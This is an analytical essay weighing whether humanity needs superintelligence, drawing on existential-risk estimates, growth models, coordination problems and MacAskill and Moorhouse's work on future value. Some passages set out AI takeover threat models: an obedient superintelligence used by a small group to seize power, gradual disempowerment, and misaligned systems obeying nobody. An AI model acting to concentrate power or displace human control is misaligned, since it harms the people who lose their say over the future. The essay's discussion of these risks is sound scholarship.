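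At the DealBook conference that month, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced models. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Max Hodak, a brain-implant entrepreneur, replied that a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hodak was objecting to what enforcing a ban would require, not addressing whether superintelligence would be worth having.

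Researchers who fear superintelligence do not necessarily want to do without it. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. MIRI's leaders think the danger is even greater, but they would still consider it a catastrophe if AGI were never built.

### Who has said what

A useful survey would include separate questions about how good the future could be without superintelligence, compared with a future with an aligned one, and about when, if ever, people should build an aligned one. It would also need to define "good" as either healthy lives on Earth or the best use of the galaxies. Until somebody runs such a survey, the best available evidence is what individuals have said.

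In this table, "unclear" means that the person's stated view on timing fits either answer about necessity.

| Person | Is superintelligence necessary? | When should people build it? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Yes, for the best futures | Once people can fully align it | His 2022 essay |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Never creating smarter-than-human minds would be "a great tragedy" | After taking the time to do it properly | The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
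| Nick Bostrom | It is the likeliest way for people now alive to live far longer | Often soon, after a short pause at AGI, if only existing people count | *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* |
| Steven Byrnes | A friendly one would be great, and he cites Soares's argument | Later is better, other things being equal, but "never" is "crazy" | *Four visions of Transformative AI success* |
| Anthony Aguirre | People may lose "surprisingly little" by using tools instead | Not until it is safe and the world has discussed it | *Keep the Future Human* |
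| Audrey Tang | No, going without STEM+ AI would be fine | Leaves the choice to a collective decision | Reply to Bensinger |
| Yuval Noah Harari | No, it is "completely unnecessary" | Not before the statement's two conditions hold | Hardin |
| Yoshua Bengio | Unclear | Once scientists can make it incapable of harming people, with more public say | Hardin |
| Stuart Russell | Unclear | After adequate safety measures | Hardin |
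| Paul Christiano | Unclear | After a pause to improve security | Patel, interview with Christiano |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Unclear | After a substantial slowdown | Patel, debate with Erdil |
| Ege Erdil | Unclear | Gives no date, but thinks it is too early to pause | Patel, debate with Kokotajlo |
| Dan Hendrycks | Unclear | After a pause in frontier training | Constantin |

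## Whether a world without superintelligence would survive and keep improving

Some people want a superintelligence mainly for protection, because they expect that without one humanity will eventually destroy itself, run out of new ideas or fall under a permanent tyranny. Bostrom argues more mildly that forgoing superintelligence leaves us with an existential risk that "looks set to increase" as other powerful technologies emerge. If he is right, even people who would be content with ordinary flourishing might need a superintelligence to keep it.

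### Risks that build up and risks taken once

A house with faulty wiring has a small chance of catching fire every year, so the total risk grows the longer a family lives there. Researchers call this a *state risk* because it comes from staying in a dangerous situation. Rewiring the house carries a *transition risk*, since the electrician might start a fire, but that danger ends when the job is finished. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are mostly state risks, while building a superintelligence is mostly a transition risk. People who want a superintelligence for protection hope that taking the transition risk once would end the state risks.

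The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about one in six. The last column of the table shows how Ord thought the main risks had changed by February 2024, when he gave the talk *The Precipice Revisited*.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years | Change by 2024 |
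|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 | Not discussed |
| Other human-made dangers, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | Not discussed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Not discussed |

Ord gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones heavily and none of the risks had changed much. He thought climate risk had fallen because the worst emissions path now looked very unlikely and scientists had ruled out some of the more extreme warming. He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and the largest funder of work on nuclear peace had pulled out.

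Ord warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, the forum writer MichaelA finds even that range surprisingly precise for such a topic. More than half of the estimated risk outside AI comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" rows, which, unlike the estimate for asteroid impacts, can't be checked against a historical record.

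Subtracting AI risk from Ord's total leaves a risk of about one in fifteen per century (1/6 − 1/10). If that risk never changed, humanity would have about a 50% chance of lasting ten centuries, since (14/15)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5. The next table also covers risks three times lower and three times higher, and two cases in which people halve the risk every century.

| Risk in the first century | What happens to it later | Chance of lasting 10 centuries | Chance of lasting 100 centuries |
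|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 45 | Stays the same | 80% | 11% |
| 1 in 15 | Stays the same | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 5 | Stays the same | 11% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 15 | Halves every century | 87% | 87% |
| 1 in 5 | Halves every century | 65% | 65% |

Over a long enough time, survival depends far more on whether people can keep lowering the risk than on how high it is today. A civilisation that starts with a one-in-five risk per century and keeps reducing it has a much better chance of lasting a hundred centuries than one whose risk stays at one in forty-five. So superintelligence is necessary for long-run survival only if nothing else can keep lowering the risk.

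These numbers also give little reason to hurry. Suppose that building a superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe but removes every other danger if it works. If those other dangers have a one in fifteen chance of causing a catastrophe each century, their cumulative risk would take more than three hundred years to reach 20%. Waiting fifty years would carry about a 3.4% risk, so it would be worthwhile if safety research could reduce the 20% to below about 17% in that time.

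### Bostrom's urn

The risk could also rise. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixed blessing). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and it cannot be uninvented. He thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than care. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew that a bomb would need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, anyone who wanted to could have destroyed a city.

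Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everybody opposes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. "Devastation" here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade, so humanity could survive it. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

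Nick Bostrom considers four remedies for "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them. People could avoid the most dangerous research, or at least develop protective technologies first. They could try to change human motives, but if one person can destroy a city, even halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. The other two remedies are extremely effective policing and strong global governance, which he thinks would together work against most black balls.

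To show what such policing might look like, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software would watch the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. He estimates that at $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output.

None of this requires a superintelligence. The software only has to recognise what people are doing, and Bostrom thinks states could already have guarded against much of the "easy nukes" kind of danger with 2019 technology. Global governance is mainly a political problem, and one sufficiently dominant superpower could provide it.

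But he acknowledges that both remedies are frightening. A despot could use the tags to crush any rebellion, and if a world government adopted a bad ideology, there might be no other country left to show that people could live differently. Ord counts a dystopia that people can never escape as an existential catastrophe. By his estimates, a surveillance system that removed all the risk of engineered pandemics would still raise the overall risk of existential catastrophe if it added more than a one-in-thirty chance of permanent tyranny.

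A fully aligned superintelligence might do better here, because it could look for bioweapons and refuse to tell a ruler about anything else it found. People could get some of this advantage from simpler software that deleted everything except evidence of a narrow list of crimes, but whoever controlled the list might abuse that power.

### What existing AI does to the danger

If governments banned superintelligence tomorrow, today's AI would still exist, so the remaining risk might be higher than one in fifteen. Ord worried in 2024 that language models would help more people learn how to engineer and release a dangerous pathogen. Very few people want to do this, but the chance that someone will try grows as more people become able to.

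The economist Charles Jones raises a more general concern in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), which describes the economy as a chain whose output depends on its weakest links. AI has to strengthen nearly all the links before growth takes off, but someone who wants to do harm may only have to break one. For example, a criminal could use an AI that is superhuman at software to hack a virology laboratory long before that AI makes everyone rich.

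If AI doubled the risk from engineered pandemics, the total risk from everything except unaligned AI would rise from one in fifteen per century to one in ten, and the chance of surviving ten centuries would fall from 50% to 35%. This is a reason to restrict what existing AI systems can do in biology. It would be a reason to build a superintelligence only if doing so reduced the danger more than other defences could, and a more capable AI could also increase the danger in the wrong hands.

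Some of those defences look promising. Ord is excited about metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and can reveal a new virus in waste water before anyone has symptoms. He also wants better air filters in shared buildings and ultraviolet light that kills germs without much harm to people. These technologies work against viruses that nobody has seen before, require little from the public and would be hard to turn into weapons. They would also prevent a lot of colds and flu, so they'd be useful even without a terrorist attack.

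Defences against an outbreak don't have to be perfect to end it. If each infected person would normally infect three others, clean air that prevented half of those infections would cut the number to 1.5. Tests and masks that prevented 40% of the rest would cut it to 0.9, and the outbreak would die out. Vaccines could then protect people against its return. Before COVID-19, most vaccines took many years to develop, and even the mumps vaccine of the 1960s, widely known as the fastest, took about four. Scientists produced several COVID-19 vaccines within a year.

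A similar defence against a cheap nuclear bomb is harder to imagine. Bostrom points out that for some weapons, attackers might keep the advantage even when all technology is as good as it can be. In that case a superintelligence couldn't build a defence either. It would have to stop people from making the weapon, which brings back the problem of surveillance.

The case for resilience is weakest on whether people will pay for it. Many people in biosecurity expected COVID-19 to cause a brief panic about pandemics, followed by the usual neglect. Ord says that even the panic never came, and he found British and American spending on defence against the next pandemic disappointing. Laboratories also kept making pathogens more dangerous to study them, even though investigators were about evenly split on whether such research had started the pandemic. It isn't clear that more intelligence would have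 helped, since experts had already recommended most of what governments failed to do.

### Fewer people, fewer ideas

A civilisation that avoids disaster could still stop improving. In *The End of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) notes that women in rich countries now have fewer than two children on average, so those countries' populations will eventually shrink without immigration. In most models of growth, living standards rise because people have new ideas, which others can use without using them up. A shrinking population produces fewer and fewer new ideas.

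In his simplest model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people. If income per person is growing at a rate *g* and the population shrinks at a rate *η*, income rises from its present level *y*₀ towards a ceiling:

*y*\* = *y*₀ × e^(*g*/*η*)

If both rates are 1% a year, the ceiling is about 2.7 times today's income. But research suggests that new ideas are getting harder to find. When Jones allows for this, the ceiling becomes:

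*y*\* = *y*₀ × (1 + *g*/(*γη*))^(*γ*/*λ*)

*λ* measures how much additional people add to the flow of ideas, and *γ* measures how much a larger population raises income in the long run. With *λ* = 1 and *γ* = 1/3, income stops rising at 4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6 times its present level, and another plausible pair of values gives 1.9. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet" because the population keeps falling after incomes have stopped rising. If the population fell by 1% a year, eight billion people would become about 54 million after 500 years and 360,000 after 1,000.

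Governments could try to raise birth rates, but in the model, even the best policy leads to an empty planet if they wait too long. By then, there is so much knowledge per person that additional people add very little to it.

In this model, average income rises until it levels off at 60% to 90% above today's, which is probably enough for ordinary flourishing if people share it reasonably well. But the population eventually disappears, and someone who wants to prevent that should presumably start with birth rates rather than superintelligence. Jones doesn't present the model as a forecast. He says that AI could keep producing new ideas, that medicine might bring the death rate close to zero, or that groups with large families might come to make up most of the population.

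AI short of superintelligence could do a lot to keep incomes growing as the population shrinks. In the version with *γ* = 1/3, research effort has to grow by about 3% a year to keep incomes growing at 1%. If the population falls by 1% a year, AI would have to make each remaining person about 4% more productive at research every year. That compounds to about fifty times after a century, which might be possible with a very good tool. After two centuries it is about 2,500 times, and it would then be hard to claim that humans were doing the research.

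But 1% growth forever is a demanding target. If AI only made up for the missing people, which takes a productivity gain of 1% a year, living standards would still rise without limit, though more and more slowly. So limited AI would probably be enough to keep the world improving for centuries. Steady exponential growth would eventually require either a growing population or something much closer to superintelligence.

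*Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Jones and his fellow economist Chris Tonetti, describes a scenario in which machines take over every task and income becomes infinite in about two centuries. If humans always have to do some of the tasks, growth slows in the long run. Even if machines eventually do every task, explosive growth takes decades to arrive, because the tasks they can't yet do hold back everything else. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) explains that many AI researchers expect much faster change. If the economists are right, a superintelligence would rescue a stagnating world more slowly than its supporters hope, but a world that refused to automate everything would also grow more slowly in the long run.

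### Hurrying through the dangerous years

Stagnation could be dangerous as well as disappointing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, write the chance that civilisation survives forever as:

*S* = e^(−*X*)

*X* is the yearly risk added up over all future time. If technology stops advancing and some risk remains, *X* is infinite and *S* is zero. They imagine a disaster that sends the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again. If this happened often enough, one would go wrong.

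A very long future is therefore possible only if the yearly risk falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the risk might rise at first and then fall towards zero, because people buy more safety as they get richer. Poor societies accept dangerous technologies to raise their incomes. Once people have most of what they want, another car or holiday matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on preventing disasters.

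If so, faster growth shortens the dangerous middle period. A stage with a yearly risk of 0.1% carries a total risk of about 9.5% if it lasts a hundred years, but 4.9% if it lasts fifty. In the paper's example, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving, and a sudden jump of ten years' worth of progress adds about 0.7 percentage points. In the paper's newest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high.

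This result doesn't necessarily support building a superintelligence quickly, because it concerns state risk, which builds up the longer the world stays in a dangerous state. Other risks depend on the steps taken rather than the time spent, as in Russian roulette, where a player who pulls the trigger six times faces the same danger whether it takes six minutes or six years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that when the danger comes from developing new technologies, speeding up may raise the total risk, lower it or leave it unchanged, and that stopping completely is safest. A reader similarly objects in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* that the danger could peak with AGI, at a level high enough to undermine the argument. The reader adds that people can also spend more on safety without slowing growth.

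The paper also assumes that progress speeds up evenly in every field and, in its more optimistic parts, that governments choose sensible policies. It states explicitly that it is not arguing against regulating risky technologies. Someone could accept all its claims and still want rapid growth from limited AI, strict rules on superintelligence and much more money for vaccines.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall at all. According to a summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he examines three arguments for a temporary "time of perils", including an earlier version of Aschenbrenner's, and finds none of them convincing. His doubt is reasonable, since no society has yet become rich enough to test the idea. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural catastrophes have less than a one-in-870,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, so people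 could in principle become very safe if they learned to control the dangers they create.

### Does competition need a gardener?

Controlling those dangers requires cooperation, and *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) argues that competition will always defeat it. The essay describes situations in which anyone can get ahead by sacrificing something valuable, so everyone eventually has to sacrifice it. Alexander calls the force behind these situations Moloch, after the god to whom people in the Bible sacrificed their children.

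Suppose a hundred boats fish in the same bay. A captain who overfishes earns an extra $1,000, but the damage costs each of the hundred boats $20. Overfishing leaves that captain $980 better off, whatever the others do. If they all overfish, each earns an extra $1,000 but loses $2,000, and no captain can prevent this alone, even though they can all foresee it.

Alexander names four things that have kept such competition from destroying everything people value: spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and the fact that companies and politicians often win by giving people what they want. Fishermen don't need to cheat to survive when fish are plentiful, for example, and can't cheat very much when their nets are small. He expects technology to weaken all four. His solution is a "Gardener", a superintelligence with human values that is powerful enough to stop the competition everywhere.

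*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to treat people as completely selfish, and that making them 95% selfish would change a great deal. If this means people give others' interests a twentieth of the weight of their own, that isn't enough to save the bay. The captain would count the $1,980 of harm to the other boats as $99, still far less than the $980 gain. Caring this much about others directly prevents only acts that hurt them at least twenty times as much as they help the person acting. But it might persuade the captains to vote for a fishing inspector and to report cheats, and a fine of $1,000 would then solve the problem.

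Countries have often solved global problems together without superintelligence. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The United States and the Soviet Union helped to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

There have also been serious failures. The two superpowers knew for decades that they could destroy each other by accident, and still built up their arsenals to a peak of about 70,000 warheads. Bostrom estimates that getting rid of all or most of them could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them.

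Countries seem to cooperate best when obeying the rules requires little sacrifice and cheating is easy to see. They do worst when they think their survival depends on having a weapon that a rival might be hiding. So Alexander is right that existing institutions are weakest against some of the worst dangers. But his conclusion requires them to fail everywhere eventually, and the record shows only that they fail sometimes. *Are there non-AI projects focused on defeating Moloch* asks whether AI is the only plausible solution, and whether anyone is working on another at the same scale. If hardly anyone has tried, the lack of a solution is weak evidence that none exists.

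His own solution is also subject to the problem it is meant to solve, because companies and countries racing to build a superintelligence can get ahead by neglecting safety, just as the captains get ahead by overfishing. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model such a race in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* and find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but raises the danger in some conditions and lowers it in others. They also find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public project can each help in some circumstances. Unless institutions like these work reasonably well *before* anyone builds a superintelligence, the race is more likely to produce the least careful competitor's system than Alexander's Gardener.

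### What it would take to prevent superintelligence

If people decide to do without a superintelligence, they also have to stop anyone from building one. Whether that would require the "exhaustive surveillance state" Hodak warns about depends on what it takes to train a dangerous system. If it takes a huge data centre full of chips that only a few companies can make, the system resembles a real nuclear bomb. Inspectors would have to watch some factories, power stations and large buildings, and most people would never notice the inspections. If it takes one graphics card and some clever code, the system resembles the bomb made of glass and batteries in Bostrom's urn argument, and governments would have to watch nearly everyone.

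The first situation could turn into the second. Aguirre proposes capping training at 10²⁷ operations, but if algorithms keep improving at the rate he cites, a system that needs that many today would need about 10²¹ in fifteen years. A single card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second could train it in about four months.

The trend may not continue, especially if governments restrict the research that drives it, as Yudkowsky and Soares want. To do that, governments would have to police ideas as well as chips. Bostrom imagines the American government trying to suppress nuclear physics in the 1930s. He expects it would fail because physicists barred from the research would speculate about the secret, someone would publish it out of vanity or on principle, and scientists abroad would discover it independently.

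A ban that lasts ten or fifteen years might need little more than chip controls and inspections that the major powers accept. A permanent ban would probably need much deeper surveillance eventually, and an authority strong enough to impose it on every country. That authority could become the tyranny that people hoped to avoid. This danger is a good argument against banning superintelligence permanently, but a much weaker argument against delaying it, if people use the time to make the world safer and learn how to align it.

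Waiting also gives people time to build the defences and institutions they would want with or without a superintelligence. Ord calls the goal "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low, and he thinks people could make substantial progress towards it over a few decades. Nielsen thinks every powerful technology, from genetic engineering to geoengineering, poses the same task, and he asks how a civilisation can keep itself safe enough as its power grows. Better monitoring for pandemics, fewer nuclear weapons and treaties that countries can verify would all lower the risk in a world that never builds a superintelligence, and would let a world that plans to build one take longer to do it.

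## Whether an aligned superintelligence would be enough

Suppose people use a long wait to learn how to align a superintelligence. Soares thinks utopia would then be almost certain, but by "aligned" he means aiming at what humanity would want on full reflection. AI companies mostly train their systems to do the tasks people give them, which is closer to intent alignment. Examples of a good email are easier to collect than examples of a just society, and a system that writes good emails is easier to sell.

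A reader said that Soares's answer of 100% was true by definition. Bensinger defended the question only as a baseline, because he expected anyone who gave a lower number to mean something different by "ideally", "good" or "problems".

Soares counts a superintelligence as misaligned if it doesn't aim at what we would ideally want. That includes a machine that perfectly obeys a cruel dictator, though it is aligned by Christiano's definition. But Soares's forecast for misaligned machines, a universe of tiny molecular squiggles, is about a machine that obeys nobody. None of his four scenarios really covers an obedient superintelligence whose operators want the wrong things.

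### Obedient machines and poor futures

According to the essay *alignment to evil*, an organisation that can aim a superintelligence at any target also gets to choose the target. Unless its members are committed to the common good, they will choose whatever they personally like, and the result will fall short of utopia for everyone else.

Operators could choose a harmful plan without being wicked. Suppose they care 2% less about each successive year, and the future could last a million years. They would accept a plan that made next year better even if it made every year from three centuries onwards worse by the same amount. A machine that carried out this plan would be intent-aligned, but it would make almost a million years worse to improve one.

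A small group could also use an obedient superintelligence to seize power. Rulers today depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. A ruler whose machines did all this work would not need their cooperation. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) reports that a surprising number of people who read his drafts thought even a global dictator might work out what was truly valuable and create a great future. He and his co-author Fin Moorhouse are doubtful. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and a dictator could likewise ask a superintelligence how to achieve his aims without asking whether they were good.

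Spreading the machines among many people avoids this problem but creates a collective action problem. If each of the hundred captains in the overfished bay had an intent-aligned adviser, each adviser would correctly report that overfishing was profitable for its captain, and the captains would still ruin the bay. But better advisers might also negotiate a way out. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make "iron-clad contracts" possible and bargaining very cheap. Each captain would be $1,000 better off if they all stopped overfishing, so they would have good reason to sign. Competition is most dangerous where one side can gain a decisive lead before the sides reach any agreement.

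People could also lose control without anybody taking it from them, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. If an economy were split evenly between firms with human managers, growing by 5% a year, and firms that left every decision to AI, growing by 10%, the human-managed share would fall to 9% after fifty years, even if every AI obeyed its owner. Governments that relied on taxes from AI firms would also have less reason to care what workers wanted.

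MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the extreme case, in which evolutionary pressures determine the long-term future and nobody chooses it. This could happen even if nearly everyone agreed about what the future should be like. People might live comfortably in such a world for a long time after losing their influence, but their comfort would depend on institutions that could function without them.

Animals have no influence to lose, and humans slaughter more than 70 billion land animals from factory farms each year. An intent-aligned machine would help a farmer raise them more cheaply. Past victims of discrimination often won their rights by protesting and going on strike, which animals can't do. Digital minds might be able to, but their makers could design them never to complain. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think giving digital minds full rights is a safe answer. Digital minds that could vote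 and multiply quickly would soon outnumber humans, and anyone who thinks human values have special importance might consider that a disaster.

### A narrow target

All these futures go wrong in ways many people would recognise. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the more surprising claim that a future could lose most of its potential value even if everyone in it were delighted. They measure value by the gambles described earlier, and set the top of the scale at the "best feasible" future, roughly the best outcome in ten thousand. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least half as much as the best feasible one, and "near-best" if it is worth at least 90% as much.

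They argue that future people will have to settle many moral questions, and that on most of them no choice is safe from every reasonable point of view.

| A choice people might make | Who might think it lost most of the value |
|---|---|
| Keep the population small and make everyone extremely happy | People who think the total amount of happiness matters |
| Fill the galaxies with machines that feel permanent bliss | People who also value knowledge, friendship and achievement |
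| Encourage rich lives full of striving and beauty | People who think only pleasant experience matters, and that the machines would have had far more of it |
| Leave most of space as a nature reserve | People who think a planet of flourishing lives is better than bare rock |
| Settle most of space | Some environmentalists, and people who give great weight to preventing suffering |

One mistake could remove most of a future's value because that value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A world of happy, free but identical people might have little value, and so might a diverse world of happy slaves. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.02.

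They also imagine that each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The expected value of a future with *N* factors is then 2^(−*N*). With five factors, that is about 3% of the maximum, and a future better than three-quarters of the alternatives is worth only 3.4%.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. If they instead all rise and fall together, because a civilisation wise enough to get one question right tends to get the others right too, the expected value is 1/(*N* + 1). The table compares the two cases.

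| Number of factors | Expected value if independent | Expected value if they move together | Chance of at least half the maximum if independent | The same chance if they move together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 15% | 29% |
| 5 | 3% | 17% | 0.08% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | Almost zero | 7% |

With five factors, the chance of getting at least half the maximum is more than 150 times higher if they move together than if they vary independently. An aligned superintelligence seems likely to make them more correlated, since one that reasoned well about animals would presumably reason well about population size. MacAskill accepts that more correlation could greatly improve the expected future without improving the average score on any factor. The model therefore illustrates well how a future that looks wonderful might fall short, but it is weak evidence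 that such a future will.

MacAskill and Moorhouse have a second argument that doesn't depend on the factors. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value keeps growing in proportion to the resources people use well, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. A common-sense utopia confined to our solar system would achieve far less.

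Extra galaxies would add little value if a hundred billion wonderful lives were already close to the best possible outcome. That would require a ceiling on value, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is surprisingly hard to define one that works. Suppose one star system full of happy people gets more than halfway to the ceiling. If we count suffering separately on the same scale, one miserable star system gets more than halfway to the worst possible score. A single miserable system would then prevent a civilisation across 10²² stars from being mostly great. If we instead subtract suffering before applying the ceiling, a universe in which vast amounts of joy and misery exactly cancel out is worth nothing, but adding one happy star system makes it mostly great.

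Both results are strange, but views without a ceiling also imply something strange: that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Plenty of people would find that harder to accept than either problem with ceilings.

Uncertainty about which moral view is right could also make a common-sense utopia count as mostly great. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, someone is equally confident in three views. On two of them, the utopia has 80% of the best future's value, and on the third it has 0.01%. The average is 53%, which is enough to count as mostly great. They reject this way of averaging because it makes a view's influence depend on the size of the universe. When astronomers discovered in the 1920s that the universe was far larger than they had thought, a person using this method would have had to give the third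 view less than a billionth of its former weight in ordinary decisions. This is a serious objection, but the alternatives they favour give the most demanding view the most influence, and someone who doubts that view may not see why it should dominate.

### Could people hit it anyway?

Even if very few possible futures are near-best, people might reach one by working out what it would be like and aiming for it. Very few ways of arranging metal produce something that can fly, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aim for the arrangements that do. Superintelligent advisers could help. Each person could run billions of simulations of how they would think after a million years of reflection, and the advisers could correct their factual mistakes.

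MacAskill and Moorhouse still doubt that moral reflection would lead most people to the same views. They compare it to a walk. Two people who start together and go ten metres in any direction will still be close, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. People who disagree about whether happiness or achievement matters more can all support better hospitals today, because health helps with both, but once everyone is healthy, they will want to build very different worlds.

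If there are objective moral truths, superintelligent advisers could probably find them, but people might not want to act on them. They might find the truths bizarre, or refuse to hear an argument that would require them to give something up. Great wealth might not make them much more generous either. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their fortunes and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that.

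This is also a problem for *full* alignment. Coherent extrapolated volition, the best-known version, would have the machine act only on wishes that people would share after reflection. If reflection makes people's wishes diverge, they may agree that nobody should starve or die unwillingly, but on little else. The machine could then secure something like a common-sense utopia but have no instructions for the other 20 billion galaxies. And if moral truths exist but humans would never come to care about them, a machine aimed at human wishes could miss them. Soares's 100% is only *nearly* true by definition, because it assumes that there is something we would ideally want and that it is good.

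People who never agree on values could still trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a few want to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority everything else, and both groups would get almost all they wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such trade is the most likely way to reach a mostly great future if few possible futures would be that good.

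Trade works less well between people who both want every galaxy. Two groups that want to fill the universe with different kinds of happy mind may not be able to do much better than split it, and with an equal split, each group would lose half of what it wanted. Trade also creates opportunities for threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless an animal lover pays. If people carried out such threats with 1% of all resources, and suffering counted the same as happiness, the future would lose only two percentage points of its value. If suffering counted a hundred times as much, the future would be worse than extinction.

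Concentrated power would prevent many trades. Suppose one person in a thousand would reach the right moral view and act on it. If a million people shared control of the future, about a thousand of them could bargain for that view, but if only ten people shared control, the chance that any of them held it would be about 1%.

MacAskill once estimated that if humanity survives and avoids a takeover by misaligned AI, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. He now puts it at 5–10%, partly because of these arguments about reflection and trade. His estimate is still far less optimistic than Soares's near-certainty of utopia. But both could be right, because in most of the futures MacAskill is considering, presumably nobody ever builds a fully aligned machine.

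MacAskill's estimate implies that preventing disaster would, by itself, secure only a small part of the possible value. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would then get 10% of the possible value, guaranteeing survival adds two percentage points of expected value (0.2 × 0.1), while making every surviving future as good as possible adds 72 (0.8 × 0.9). He admits that he doesn't know how anyone would improve those futures nearly as well as they could prevent disaster, and he considers this the best argument against his position.

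### Viatopia

If nobody knows what the best future looks like, aiming straight for it is risky. Past generations have designed many utopias that later generations found appalling. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill proposes aiming instead for "viatopia", a society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares people in this position to a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but knows that a good education will keep the options open. More precisely, a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future.

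Such a society would have things useful for almost any goal, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, ways to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and settle disputes in ways that let better arguments win. MacAskill contrasts this with fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. As superintelligence arrived, many problems would be urgent at once, and people would need a way to choose between, for example, curing diseases sooner and slowing down to make better decisions.

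One reader objected to the word "we", saying that if humanity could have a productive discussion about where it wanted to go, it would already have had one. Another asked whether a safe, aligned superintelligence wouldn't be much better than humans at answering such questions.

The second reader is probably right about a fully aligned machine, which might build a viatopia as its first act. An intent-aligned one would help only if its operators wanted other people to keep a say. The first reader's objection is harder to answer, because the most important decisions may come before the abundance that would make them easier. Still, a viatopia needs much less agreement than a utopia. People with opposite ideals can all want to avoid war and be able to change their minds later.

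Nothing in the list obviously requires superintelligence, either. A superintelligence would bring abundance and advanced science sooner, but people could start working today on the rules for making decisions, and that may well be the harder task.

### What the ants would want

Even operators with excellent aims might be unable to tell a superintelligence what to do. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer imagines that ants have aligned humans with the ants' interests. He writes seven short memoirs by these humans, who follow different instructions in each.

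| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only tasks that ants understand | They build bridges and spear anteaters, then watch helplessly as disease destroys the colonies |
| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters near a colony | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| Study freely, but act for the ants much as before | They identify a deadly fungus and do little about it |
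| Only give the ants information | They can't explain infection to an ant |
| Use their own knowledge, but only in ways ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but can't develop a medicine |
| Anything that leaves the anthill unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect ants that never leave Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans do | A council argues over theories and sends some ants off at close to the speed of light |

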